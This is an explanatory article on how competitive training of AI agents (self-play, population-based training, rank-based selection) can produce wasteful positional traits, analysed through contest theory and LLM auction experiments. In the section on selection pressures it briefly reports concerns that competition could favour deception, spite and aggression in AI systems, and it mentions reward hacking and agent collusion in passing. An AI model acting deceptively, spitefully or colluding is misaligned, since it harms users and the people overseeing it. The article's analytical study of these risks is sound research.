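# Wasteful positional traits in AI agents trained against each other

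## What a wasteful positional trait is and how agents are trained against each other

The peacock's tail is biology's stock example of a trait that heavily burdens its owner and helps only when it is bigger than those of rivals. Growing the tail takes energy and carrying it attracts predators, but peahens favour showier males, so a male with a modest tail leaves fewer offspring. If every male doubled his tail, none would gain an advantage with peahens and all would be easier to catch. AI developers often train agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) by making them compete with one another, and the companies that sell AI also compete. Either kind of competition might produce similarly wasteful traits.

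In *Darwinian markets and sub-optimal AI*, the computer scientist Alan Dix (2021) made the comparison for online advertising. Dix supposes that a platform spends ten times as much on the service itself, such as a search engine or social network, as on the algorithms that choose which advertisements each user sees. An algorithm that needs 50% more computing power and targets advertisements 10% better then adds only about 5% to the company's costs and lets it charge 10% more. The platform adopts it, but its rivals do too, so the advantage disappears and they all keep paying for the extra computing. Dix concludes that such algorithms "yield no return for anyone".

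The ten-to-one ratio is a guess (Dix suspects the real one is a lot higher), and the essay has no measurements from an actual platform. Dix also concedes that platforms reach different audiences and can adjust their prices to match the quality of their targeting, both of which reduce the pressure to compete. In a later series of posts, *The Abomination of AI* (2026), Dix explains runaway growth in the AI industry mainly by network effects, where each user makes a product more valuable to the next. Network effects don't require a wasteful trait. The competitors in the 2021 essay are also companies that choose their software on purpose. Whether an agent can pick up such a trait through training is a separate question that requires a more exact definition.

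### Three tests and a worked example

A positional trait is one whose benefit depends on having more of it than one's rivals. Many are harmless, and some are useful. For example, a runner who trains only to beat other runners still gets fit. A positional trait is wasteful if it benefits its holder whatever the rival does (private gain), leaves everyone worse off when all have it than when nobody has it (shared loss), and does not help outside the competition (no outside use).

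Take two agents that earn the following amounts, with agent A's earnings first:

| | B lacks the trait | B has the trait |
|---|---|---|
| A lacks the trait | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| A has the trait | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

On a separate task that each agent does alone, an agent scores 20 without the trait and 19 with it.

Private gain holds because the trait raises A's payoff from 10 to 13 if B lacks it, and from 5 to 8 if B has it. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for B. Shared loss holds because each agent gets 8 when both have the trait and 10 when neither does. The total falls from 20 when neither has the trait to 18 when one does, and to 16 when both do. There is no outside use, since 19 is less than 20.

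One way to read these numbers is that the trait transfers 5 from the rival to the agent that has it, and that agent also loses 2. If only one agent has the trait, that agent therefore gains 3 overall. If both have it, the transfers cancel and each agent loses 2.

When a choice benefits each player individually but leaves both worse off if both make it, the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a problem from game theory. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which a prisoner who confesses serves 1 year instead of 2 if the other lies, and 7 instead of 8 if the other confesses. Both therefore confess and serve 7 years each, though they would have served 2 each if both had lied. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing course alone. The two agents at 8 and 8 are in the same position,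 because whichever drops the trait first falls to 5.

Small changes to the numbers give quite different cases. If an agent with the trait earned only 4 against another holder, it would do better to drop the trait and earn 5, so the trait would help only while it was rare and would stop spreading before every agent had it. If two holders earned 11 each, the trait would be an improvement. If the solo score rose to 25, the competition would teach a useful skill but use a lot of resources to do it. Whether to call that waste would depend on how valuable the skill was and whether it could be taught with fewer resources.

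The tests also require more than examining the finished agents, because a final result of 8 and 8 doesn't show whether 10 and 10 was ever possible. A proper check needs versions of the agent with and without the trait, matches between all the pairings, and a task outside the competition.

### Learning among other learners

All the training methods discussed here build on reinforcement learning. An agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action according to its policy (usually a neural network that turns observations into actions) and receives a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

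Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents into one environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard statement of what agent *i* tries to maximise:

Jⁱ(π¹, …, πⁿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rⁱ(sₜ, aₜ¹, …, aₜⁿ) ]

Here π¹ to πⁿ are the policies of all *n* agents, sₜ is the state of the environment at time *t*, the *a* terms are the agents' actions, Rⁱ is the reward to agent *i*, γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over chance. Agent *i*'s reward depends on the other agents' actions, which is what matters for positional traits. As the other agents learn, the behaviour that serves agent *i* best changes, even if nothing else in the environment does.

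In this basic form, each agent receives a reward for its own results. The algorithm doesn't copy anything between agents or remove any agent. Behaviours disappear only because each agent stops doing what earns it little reward. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way in a simulated fruit market, where they learned to grow, trade and eat fruit. Some learned to carry goods from places where prices were low to places where prices were high. Trade can benefit both sides, so an agent there can gain without making another worse off. But the same kind of learning would harm the two agents in the example. The first to discover the trait raises its reward from 10 to 13 and keeps the trait. The other's reward drops to 5, then rises to 8 when it adopts the trait too. Each agent's own changes raised its reward,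 but both end up with less than they started with.

### Self-play

Self-play is training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. In the simplest version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the current policy plays against the most recent saved copy and learns from the results, with a reward for beating that copy. The algorithm then copies the learner's network to serve as the next opponent and, usually, as the starting point for the next round. It stops using older versions.

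Other versions of self-play keep the learner's past selves as opponents. Fictitious self-play draws opponents evenly from the whole history. A variant has a setting, δ, that controls how far back to go. The learner plays against all its past selves when δ is 0 and only the latest when δ is 1. Prioritised fictitious self-play picks opponents by their results, for example by more often choosing those the learner tends to lose to. None of these choices would by itself remove a trait that passes the private-gain test, because such a trait helps an agent against both old opponents that lack it and new ones that have it.

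An agent trained against a copy of itself always has an opponent of about the right strength. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never get a reward to learn from. They also see a limit to training against copies. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, as agents improve, they narrow their play to a small set of strategies that beat one another in a circle, and they stop meeting anything new.

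Self-play is best known from games. *SPADE* (2026) traces it from OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, to language models. The newer versions often have little to do with beating a rival for its own sake. One system in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) has a single model alternate between planting bugs in software and fixing them. Fixing bugs is useful outside the contest, so the skill this training aims to build would fail the no-outside-use test.

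### Population-based training

Population-based training means training many agents at once and replacing the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to tune a network's hyperparameters, the settings that govern learning, such as how large each adjustment to the network is.

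Each agent in the population starts with its own network and settings and trains for a while by ordinary reinforcement learning. The algorithm then scores each agent on its last ten episodes. In one version, it ranks the whole population, and an agent in the bottom 20% loses what it had learned and copies the network and settings of a randomly chosen agent in the top 20%. The agent then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 and resumes training. Reward therefore shapes each agent's behaviour between rankings, while the ranking determines which networks survive. With 40 agents on a set of 3D tasks, the method raised average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level.

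Each agent in that experiment did its tasks alone, so a rival could lower its rank but not its score. A year later, in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to compete directly in Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. The agents played with and against one another in teams of two. Winning comes too rarely to learn from directly, so reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximise its own set of internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag.

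From time to time, the algorithm compared one agent with another from the population and used their past matches to estimate how likely a team of the first was to beat a team of the second. If the estimate was below the paper's threshold of 70%, the losing agent copied the better one's policy, internal rewards and settings, then tried small changes to the rewards and settings. The internal rewards could therefore be anything, as long as agents that learned from them won. Selecting agents by comparison with others, instead of by their own score, also affects which traits survive.

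### Why the scores of a zero-sum game cannot show waste

Capture the Flag, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum if the designers reward only the result, meaning that the players' payoffs always add up to zero. The shared-loss test can never succeed in such a game, because the total would have to fall for every player to be worse off than before.

Economists face the same obstacle when they try to measure inefficiency. The price of anarchy is the best total players could reach divided by the total they get in the worst equilibrium. For the two agents above, it is 20 divided by 16, or 1.25. *Noisy Games* (2023) compares this measure across several small games, including Matching Pennies, in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the faces match. The ratio is undefined there because the total in the denominator is zero. Adding a constant to the payoffs makes the division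 possible, but the total is still the same however the players behave.

A trait can still be wasteful when the agents' total earnings stay the same. Suppose the trait's cost of 2 is electricity, which the designers leave out of the reward. Each agent then earns 10 if neither has the trait or both do. If only one has it, that agent earns 15 and the other earns 5. An agent still earns more with the trait, whether or not the other has it, so training will still produce it. Because the total is always 20, nothing in the scores will look wrong, and the loss will appear on the electricity bill instead.

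In zero-sum training, one place to look for wasteful traits is in the use of resources that the reward leaves out, especially computation. For example, the Capture the Flag agents trained on 1,920 parallel streams of games and were selected by their probability of winning, with no penalty for computation. An agent could have used far more computation to win slightly more often without being penalized, though the agents all had the same basic network design, which left little room for this. Heavy computation is not necessarily wasteful. It gave these agents the skill to win more often than strong human players on maps that neither had seen before.

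The other place to look is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks other than the one trained on. Competitive skill can be narrow. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents that learned a card game largely by self-play, varied how often an agent practised against fixed outside opponents instead of copies of itself. Changing only that setting produced a training recipe that was the best against four outsiders (a random player, a rule-based program and two language models) but one of the weakest against other trained agents. All of these opponents play the same card game, so the result doesn't show whether the agent got better at anything else.

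### What the term leaves out

Wasteful positional traits are easy to confuse with other problems in training. Reward hacking is scoring well without doing what the designers intended, whereas an agent with a wasteful trait may be doing exactly what they intended, which was to win. Ordinary overfitting is learning the quirks of the training material, which an agent can do without a rival. Collusion is close to the opposite of a wasteful positional trait. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for agents that cooperate where people want them to compete, as in markets.

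Wasteful positional traits are hardest to distinguish from reward hacking. *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* treats the peacock's tail as an example of selection having "hacked" an easily seen proxy for fitness. A trait can be both positional waste and a reward hack if agents compete to impress a judge who measures the wrong thing.

### Selection pressures beyond the training run

Training only partly determines which agents exist. In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve by influencing how they adapt to the demands of their environment. They distinguish these from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing adapts.

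They compare gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network to bring it closer to its training objective, to the development of a single organism. The choices developers, customers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban are more like survival and reproduction. They think gradient descent is the most prominent pressure on today's strongest systems, but that replacing models according to their performance after release could come to matter more. Population-based training combines gradient descent and selection between models in a single run. AI agents can change much faster than animals because developers can rewrite and recombine their software, and the agents can pass on large amounts of information almost instantly.

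They think competition plausibly favoured vengefulness, aggression, deception and spite towards outsiders in human evolution. It could favour the same traits in AI systems if developers select them by performance relative to others or give them directly opposed goals. They present this as a possibility, based on theory and an analogy with people. Their concerns also cover more than wasteful traits. For example, they worry about new capabilities that agents develop by exploiting each other's weaknesses, some of which, such as the tool use that agents learned in a game of hide and seek, might be very useful elsewhere.

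The report's main experimental example is a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, who had populations of language-model agents play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, with later agents able to inherit successful strategies. Claude populations kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, while GPT-4 populations began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. These are old models, and the agents could cooperate or act selfishly but had no wasteful trait to acquire. Still, the same selection procedure produced different results with different starting models, so selection pressure alone does not determine the outcome.

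Hammond and colleagues ask whether rewarding agents for relative rather than absolute performance makes them more prone to conflict, and whether any such effect lasts through further training or carries over to unfamiliar tasks. They say such questions are largely unanswered.

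## Contests in which rivals' spending cancels out

Trees in a forest grow tall largely because their neighbours do. A trunk takes a lot of energy to build, and if every tree were half as high, each would get about as much light as it does now. But a tree that stayed short while its neighbours grew would stand in deep shade. Similarly, a stag with larger antlers is more likely to win fights over females, but if all stags grew larger ones, roughly the same stags would win, and each would have more bone to regrow every year.

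In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described this kind of escalation as an arms race, in which each side adapts to the other's adaptations. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on simulated pursuit games, summarises the four endings that Dawkins and Krebs proposed: one side drives the other to extinction, one side wins by reaching its own best form first, the two settle at an equilibrium, or they go round in cycles. Dawkins and Krebs also warned that success rates are a poor guide to whether a race is under way. Predators can improve for a long time without catching more prey, because the prey improve too.

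Forests seem to have reached an equilibrium. Trees stop growing at the height where another metre would take more energy than the extra light would provide, although they would all be better off if they were all shorter. Economists have a model for calculating how much rivals spend before they stop.

### How much equal rivals spend

A contest is a competition in which every entrant pays for its effort, whether or not it wins the prize. In the best-known version, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If a player spends x, the others together spend Y and the prize is worth V, the player's expected payoff is

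V · x/(x + Y) − x

Spending one more unit costs 1 and raises the player's expected winnings by about V·Y/(x + Y)². The player should therefore keep spending until that gain has fallen to 1. If there are N equal players who all spend the same amount, then Y is (N − 1)x and the total is Nx. Putting these into the condition gives V(N − 1)/(N²x) = 1, and so

x = V(N − 1)/N²

This is the contest's Nash equilibrium, in which the players together spend V(N − 1)/N. Dissipation is the share of the prize's value that the players together spend trying to win it, so here it is (N − 1)/N. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) obtains the same rate for one kind of signalling tournament.

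Adding rivals to a contest lowers what each one spends but raises the total. When two players compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25, so together they spend half the prize. Each wins half the time and so expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. When ten players compete, each spends only 9, but together they spend 90, and each expects to gain 10 − 9 = 1.

The spending doesn't change anyone's chances. If the two players spent 1 each instead of 25, each would still win half the time and would expect 49. The trouble is that either could then do much better by spending more, as the expected payoffs show (rounded, with A's first):

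| | B spends 1 | B spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 1 | 49, 49 | 3, 71 |
| A spends 25 | 71, 3 | 25, 25 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so heavy spending meets the tests of private gain and shared loss. If players can choose any amount, the private gain has a limit, because the best reply to a rival that spends 100 or more is to spend nothing.

The formula applies whether or not the effort has any use outside the contest. In *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), the platform running the contests wants the work that entrants do, so dissipation of 90% would benefit it, whereas the same dissipation would harm a forest. A lone entrant would make no effort, two entrants together put in half the prize's value, and a third raises the total only to two thirds. A platform with plenty of workers therefore gets the most out of them by spreading them evenly over its contests.

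### Contests that use up the whole prize

In a Tullock contest, a player who spends less can still win by luck. Without luck, the highest spender always wins, and the contest becomes an all-pay auction. No fixed bid can then be an equilibrium. If both players bid 25, for example, either could bid 26 and win for certain. The players have to randomize their bids instead. With two players and a prize of 100, each picks an amount between 0 and 100, all equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30% of the time, so it brings in 30 on average, which equals its cost. The same is true of every other bid, so each player expects to gain nothing, and together they spend 100 on average.

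*Search Contests* (2026) finds the same total in a different setting. Each player pays for random draws until one is good enough to keep, and the player who keeps the best draw wins. Suppose four players compete for a prize of 100 and each draw costs 1. In equilibrium, each player keeps a draw only if it is in the top 4% of possible results, which takes 25 draws on average. The four players therefore spend an average of 25 each, and their total spending equals the prize. Doubling the price of a draw halves the average number of draws and leaves total spending at 100. An AI agent that generates many candidate answers and submits the best one is in much the same position.

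The war of attrition, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in the 1970s, replaces bids with time. Two animals display at each other over a piece of food until one gives up. Say the food is worth 100 points and each animal loses 1 point for every minute it stays. Staying another minute is worthwhile if the rival has at least a 1% chance of quitting in that minute. In the equilibrium where both animals behave alike, each quits at a rate of 1% a minute, so staying and leaving are equally good at every moment. An animal that leaves at the start gets zero, so the expected payoff of every other plan is also zero. On average, the first animal gives up after 50 minutes, when the two have lost 100 points between them.

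In a much less wasteful equilibrium, one animal is certain to stay for more than 100 minutes, so the other does best to leave at once, and neither spends anything. Rivals can settle on that outcome if both can see some difference between them, such as which one arrived first. Two copies of the same agent that start a match in identical positions have no such difference.

### What keeps spending down

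Players waste the most when they are equally matched. Suppose two players compete in a Tullock contest for 100, but player B must spend four times as much as player A for each unit of effort. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for a single battle between unequal players. Here, A puts in 16 units of effort and B puts in 4, and A wins 80% of the time. Each spends 16, for a total of 32, compared with 50 if they were equal. Neither has much reason to try hard when A is so much stronger.

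Self-play removes this limit because evenly matched opponents spend the most. Population-based training also makes opponents more evenly matched by removing weaker agents.

Waste also falls when each further unit of effort costs more than the last. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* uses a cost of c·eᵈ for effort e, which has this property when d is above 1. No player would put in more than (V/c)^(1/d), the point at which effort costs as much as the prize is worth. For a prize of 100 and c = 1, that ceiling is 100 units if d is 1 and only 10 if d is 2. Solving for the equilibrium again with this cost gives a dissipation of (N − 1)/(dN), so when d is 2, two players together lose a quarter of the prize instead of half, and ten lose 45% instead of 90%.

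Contests with several rounds also have a discouragement effect, in which an early win makes the rest of the contest lopsided and both sides ease off. An example is a best-of-three match for a prize of 100 in which each battle is a Tullock contest. If the score reaches 1–1, each player spends 25 on the last battle and expects a net gain of 25. A player leading 1–0 has 75 at stake in the second battle, because it gets 100 if it wins and expects 25 if it loses. The player behind has only 25 at stake. The leader spends about 14 and the other about 5, whereas each spent about 16 in the opening battle. Over the whole match, the two players together spend 64 on average, which is more than the 50 they would spend on a single battle but well below the prize.

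Making a contest longer doesn't necessarily bring total spending close to the value of the prize. Deng and colleagues prove that spending stays below the prize in any contest that can end after a finite number of battles, and show that it never gets close, however long the contest, if only the number of wins matters and not their order. Best-of-K matches are like this, and so is a tug-of-war, in which a player has to get a certain number of wins ahead. An early lead in these contests lasts, and it can grow until the player behind stops trying.

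Spending approaches the full value of the prize when leads are easily lost. For example, if the prize goes to the first player to win K battles in a row, a single defeat wipes out all progress, and the players spend almost everything the prize is worth as K grows. Deng and colleagues find that this requires the leader to still have a reason to push for the final win, and the player behind to always have a good chance of turning the contest round. A tug-of-war that randomly returns to its starting point can meet both conditions.

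Training could weaken the discouragement effect for a related reason. An agent that falls behind within a match may learn to stop spending, but the next match starts level again, so few leads last over a whole training run. The comparison with Deng and colleagues' model is loose, because their players plan for the whole contest, while a learning agent doesn't plan for its later training.

### What an AI agent spends

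An AI agent can spend effort in several ways. A game-playing program can examine more possible continuations before each move. A language model can generate more tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before it answers. An agent can also store and consult more of its past, or run on faster hardware to act before its rivals, as trading firms do in financial markets.

An agent controls only some of these traits during training. It usually controls how long it reasons, because its policy determines when to stop and answer, so ordinary reinforcement learning can lengthen its reasoning directly. Developers tend to fix the network size and the hardware. Those grow when developers choose bigger or faster systems because they win, or when population-based training is set up to alter them.

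*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models how many tokens an agent will use on a task when it pays for them. Its net reward from using x tokens is

αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx

M is the highest accuracy the language model can reach, α converts accuracy into reward for the agent, k is how quickly accuracy approaches its maximum, and c is the price per token. Each extra token helps less than the one before, so the best choice is the point where its benefit has fallen to its price:

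x* = ln(αMk/c)/k

For example, let αM be 100 and k be 0.001. At a price of 0.01 per token, the agent should use about 2,300 tokens, which gets it 90% of the highest possible reward before costs. If the price falls to 0.001, it should use about 4,600 tokens and get 99%. Each tenfold price cut adds another 2,300 tokens. At a price of zero there is no best amount, because one more token always adds some reward. The agent then uses tokens up to whatever cap its developers have set.

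That agent works alone, and its extra tokens improve its accuracy at least somewhat. In a contest, extra tokens may bring no benefit. If the reward counts only wins, the cost term drops out of the Tullock payoff and leaves V · x/(x + Y), which rises with x whatever the rivals spend. All the players therefore spend up to the cap. If the cap rises from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, two equal agents still each win half the time, but the computing bill is ten times higher.

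The limits on spending described above also disappear. Unequal strength, rising costs and discouragement limit spending by making effort not worth its cost, and here effort costs the agent nothing. The value of the prize no longer limits spending either. No sensible player who pays for its own effort would spend more than 100 to win 100. But if ten agents compete for that prize and running each one up to its cap costs the developers 50, the developers pay 500 in total.

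Agents in real training may spend less than the cap allows. If another thousand tokens improve the chance of winning only slightly, luck in the results can hide the improvement, and the agent doesn't learn to use them. Luck is less likely to limit spending this way when a tiny edge decides the winner, as in an all-pay auction, and selecting agents by rank can push spending higher still. Customers are in a different position from agents in training because those who pay by the token have a reason to use fewer. Some providers let customers set how much effort a model makes, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examines the economics of that choice.

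### Experiments with AI agents in contests

Few researchers have put AI agents into contests like these, and fewer have compared the agents' spending with the equilibrium. The clearest results come from learning algorithms that economists and computer scientists use for contests too complicated to solve with a formula. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) applied several of these algorithms to two-player Tullock contests, some with equal players and some with a weak and a strong one. No formula for the equilibrium is known even with equal players, so the paper measured how much a player could still gain by changing its strategy. Every algorithm brought that gain below one part in ten thousand within two seconds.

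*Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, on an elimination contest, in which the winners of one round meet in the next. The trained agents also ended up close to equilibrium, where they could gain almost nothing by changing their strategies. Agents that disliked risk put in less effort, as theory predicts and as earlier experiments with people had found. Both studies subtracted the cost of effort from the agents' payoffs, and they suggest that agents trained this way waste about as much effort as theory predicts.

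People often overspend in contests. In the laboratory experiment in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025), average effort ranged from 16.5 to 18.9 across the four versions of the contest, while the best level was 13.3 or 15, depending on who had cheated. *Going... going... wrong* (2021) found that bidders in all-pay auctions bid above the equilibrium when they placed a low or moderate value on the prize. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might overspend in the same way.

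*Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test. It reports a set of all-pay auctions between OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now old. Three bidders each received a random value for the prize between 0 and 99 and were told to maximise their long-run profit. After each round they saw the results and could revise their plans. Five experiments of 15 rounds produced 225 bids. In equilibrium, a bidder who values the prize at v bids 2v³/(3 × 99²), which is only 8.5 when the prize is worth 50 and about 50 when it is worth 90.

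The models bid less than the prize was worth to them 95% of the time and more than it was worth in under 1% of cases. A bid below the prize's value can still be far above the equilibrium, though. Equilibrium bids in a first-price auction, where only the winner pays, are two thirds of the bidder's value, or 33 on average, compared with 16.5 in the all-pay auction. The all-pay bids looked like the lowest of the four auction types that Shah and colleagues tried, but a statistical test found no significant difference between them and the first-price bids. If the models did bid about the same in both, they were overspending heavily in the all-pay auction. However, the bids varied so much that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

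*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a larger study with newer models, but it gives less detail. It had 25 models play 38 games, including an all-pay auction. The models cooperated between 1.5% and 71.5% of the time, but their competitiveness scores were all between 0.28 and 0.38. Those scores combine the all-pay auction with three other games, and the paper gives no separate figure for spending in the auction, though another researcher could calculate one from the public data.

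Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, looked for studies comparing language models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions and found none. Shah and colleagues compared their all-pay results with earlier findings about people, but had no human bidders of their own. Teo predicts that language models will play the textbook equilibrium in well-known games because the solutions are in their training text. In a two-player contest for a prize of 100, each model would then spend 25, while people tend to spend more. The evidence from other auctions is mixed. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the textbook advice is to bid exactly what the prize is worth to you. The GPT-4 bidders did so only 22% of the time, but Affonso reports that the newer models bid close to their true values.

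The language models in these studies had also been trained beforehand, so their bids are weak evidence of what training in a contest would produce. In every one of these experiments, with people or with AI, effort or bids reduced the contestants' own payoffs. None tested contests without that reduction, where theory predicts the most waste. Researchers could do so by training the same agents twice in a two-player Tullock contest for a prize of 100, with effort subtracted from the reward in only one of the runs. The theory predicts that agents will spend about 25 each when effort is subtracted and up to the cap when it isn't.

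## Selecting agents by rank instead of by score

An agent that learns only from its own earnings has no reason to spend more than 25 in a two-player Tullock contest for a prize of 100. Selecting agents by rank can give it one. The table shows what two agents expect to earn if each spends either 25 or 50 (rounded, with A's earnings first):

| | B spends 25 | B spends 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 25 | 25, 25 | 8, 17 |
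| A spends 50 | 17, 8 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by spending 25 than by spending 50, so ordinary reinforcement learning should lead both agents to spend 25. But if the developer replaces the agent that earned less with a copy of the other, an agent that spends 50 against a rival's 25 survives. It earns 8 points less than if it had spent 25, but its rival earns 17 less and is replaced. Once both agents spend 50, neither earns anything.

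The extra spending passes the private-gain test if the benefit is measured as survival, but not if it is measured as earnings. Survival is what matters under relative selection, which keeps agents because they score higher than others, whatever their own scores are.

### Spite and small populations

Spite means accepting a loss in order to impose a larger loss on a rival. In 1970, the biologist William Hamilton asked whether any animal would be "ready to harm itself in order to harm another more". Another biologist proposed territorial birds as an example in 1977. In response, two mathematical papers argued in 1979 that this kind of spite could survive only to a small extent and in small populations. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) described Hamilton's question as far from resolved.

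In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (1988), the economist Mark Schaffer explained why population size matters. He calls a strategy stable if, when every agent uses it, a single agent that switches to another strategy cannot earn more than the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, an agent that switches cannot earn more than it did before. The two conditions differ because switching can lower an agent's earnings while lowering everyone else's even more.

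Suppose each contest has n players, picked at random from a population of M, and one agent uses a different strategy from the rest. Any other agent has a probability of (n − 1)/(M − 1) of being in the same contest as the odd one out, and only then do the odd one's choices affect its earnings. To come out ahead of the others, the odd one should therefore maximise

own payoff − (n − 1)/(M − 1) × a rival's payoff

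The fraction measures how much harming a rival is worth. It is 1 if the whole population meets in one contest. Taking a point from every rival is then worth as much as gaining one. If agents meet in pairs, the fraction is 1/(M − 1), which is close to zero in a large population.

Neill (2004) explains in *Evolutionary stability for large populations* that an agent never plays against itself, so in a finite population the agent with a harmful strategy is the only one that never suffers from it. An infinite population would not have this effect.

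Relative selection can destroy cooperation even when each agent would gain more by cooperating. Suppose four agents can each put 1 unit into a shared pot, which is then multiplied by five and split equally. Each unit returns 1.25 to the agent that contributed it. If all four contribute, each gains 4. If one holds back, it gains 3.75 and the others gain 2.75, so holding back lowers that agent's gain by 0.25 but puts it 1 unit ahead of the others. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, use this kind of game to show that selection in a small population will probably favour agents that don't contribute. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, give a two-player example in which the ordinary equilibrium gives each player 4 and the only stable strategy gives each of them nothing.

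### Spending the whole prize and more

The same reasoning gives the stable level of spending in a Tullock contest. Let all N agents in a population compete for one prize worth V. If one agent spends x and the others spend y each, the first agent's lead over any one of them is

V · x/(x + (N − 1)y) − x − [V · y/(x + (N − 1)y) − y]

Starting from x = y, another unit of spending raises the agent's own expected winnings by V(N − 1)/(N²y). It also lowers each rival's by V/(N²y). The ordinary equilibrium counts only the first effect. Under relative selection both count, and together they come to V/(Ny). Setting this equal to the unit's cost of 1 gives

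y = V/N

The N agents together spend V, so dissipation is 100% however many agents there are. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) introduced this analysis. For two agents and a prize of 100, selecting by rank instead of by score doubles each agent's spending from 25 to 50 and cuts its profit from 25 to zero. Neither agent could then gain rank by changing its spending. If one cut its spending to 25, it would earn 8 instead of zero, but its rival would earn 17 and so rank higher.

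Losses become possible when the contest is more decisive, meaning that the same advantage in effort raises the chance of winning by more. Economists model this by raising each player's effort to a power r before calculating the chances of winning. If r is 1.5, an agent that spends twice as much as its rival wins 74% of the time instead of 67%. Total spending at the stable strategy is r times the prize, or 150 for a prize of 100. Each of two agents spends 75 and wins half the time, so it loses 25 on average. In the ordinary equilibrium, each would spend 37.5 and gain 12.5 on average.

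An agent in that position could stop its losses by spending nothing. But its rival would then win the prize every time and make a profit of 25, so relative selection would remove the agent that spent nothing. Economists call spending above the value of the prize overdissipation.

The extreme case is the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid, win or lose. Two agents under relative selection bid anything from 0 to 200 for a prize of 100, with every amount equally likely, and together spend 200 on average. With ten agents, the average total is about 111. Leininger calculated these figures in *Is it really Overdissipation?* (2019) but objects to calling this "overdissipation", meaning spending more than the prize is worth, because in nature a prize comes out of a limited stock and whatever the winner takes is lost to the others. When two animals compete over 100 units of food, the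 difference between winning and losing is therefore 200, and neither animal spends more than that.

The objection better describes what the contestants stand to lose, but it doesn't reduce the developer's cost. A developer who runs two agents in the contest with r at 1.5 pays for 150 units of effort under either description. Leininger's argument implies that relative selection makes agents compete as if the prize were N/(N − 1) times as large. Two agents spend 100% more effort than they ordinarily would, ten spend 11% more and a hundred spend 1% more.

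Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, prove that the same ratio holds when agents don't know how many rivals will take part. If agents also choose whether to pay an entry fee, they enter at least as often under relative selection as in the ordinary equilibrium. Fees and effort together can then exceed the prize, even in contests that are not very decisive.

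People's overspending in laboratory contests does not clearly confirm the theory. A wish to beat others is one possible cause, but Gu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which impulsiveness explained more of the overspending than any other factor. An agent, too, may overspend because it has learned badly rather than because it is spiteful.

### Which agents the algorithm compares

Most multi-agent training pairs off agents from a larger population. In *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2013), Konrad and Morath derive the stable spending for this case. If an agent's survival depends on its average earnings compared with everyone else's, equal rivals each spend

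(V/4) × M/(M − 1)

With a prize of 100, that is 50 in a population of two, 33 in a population of four and about 26 in a population of 30. In the population of 30, hurting one rival does little for an agent's position because it still has 28 other rivals.

Konrad and Morath also let the rivals divide the prize peacefully instead of fighting. A player that considers only its own earnings expects 25 from a fight between equals, so it accepts any share of at least 25. Under relative selection in a population of four, it refuses anything below 33, even though it would now expect only 17 from a fight. In a population of two, it accepts only an even split. Players in a small population therefore fight more often and use more resources in each fight.

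Chalub and Souza find a similar limit in the hawk-dove game, a standard model of animal conflict in which two animals compete for a resource. A hawk fights for it, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. Two hawks injure each other. When the resource was worth 3 points and the loser of a fight lost 10, a single hawk was more likely to take over a small population than chance alone would predict, but less likely in populations of more than 13.

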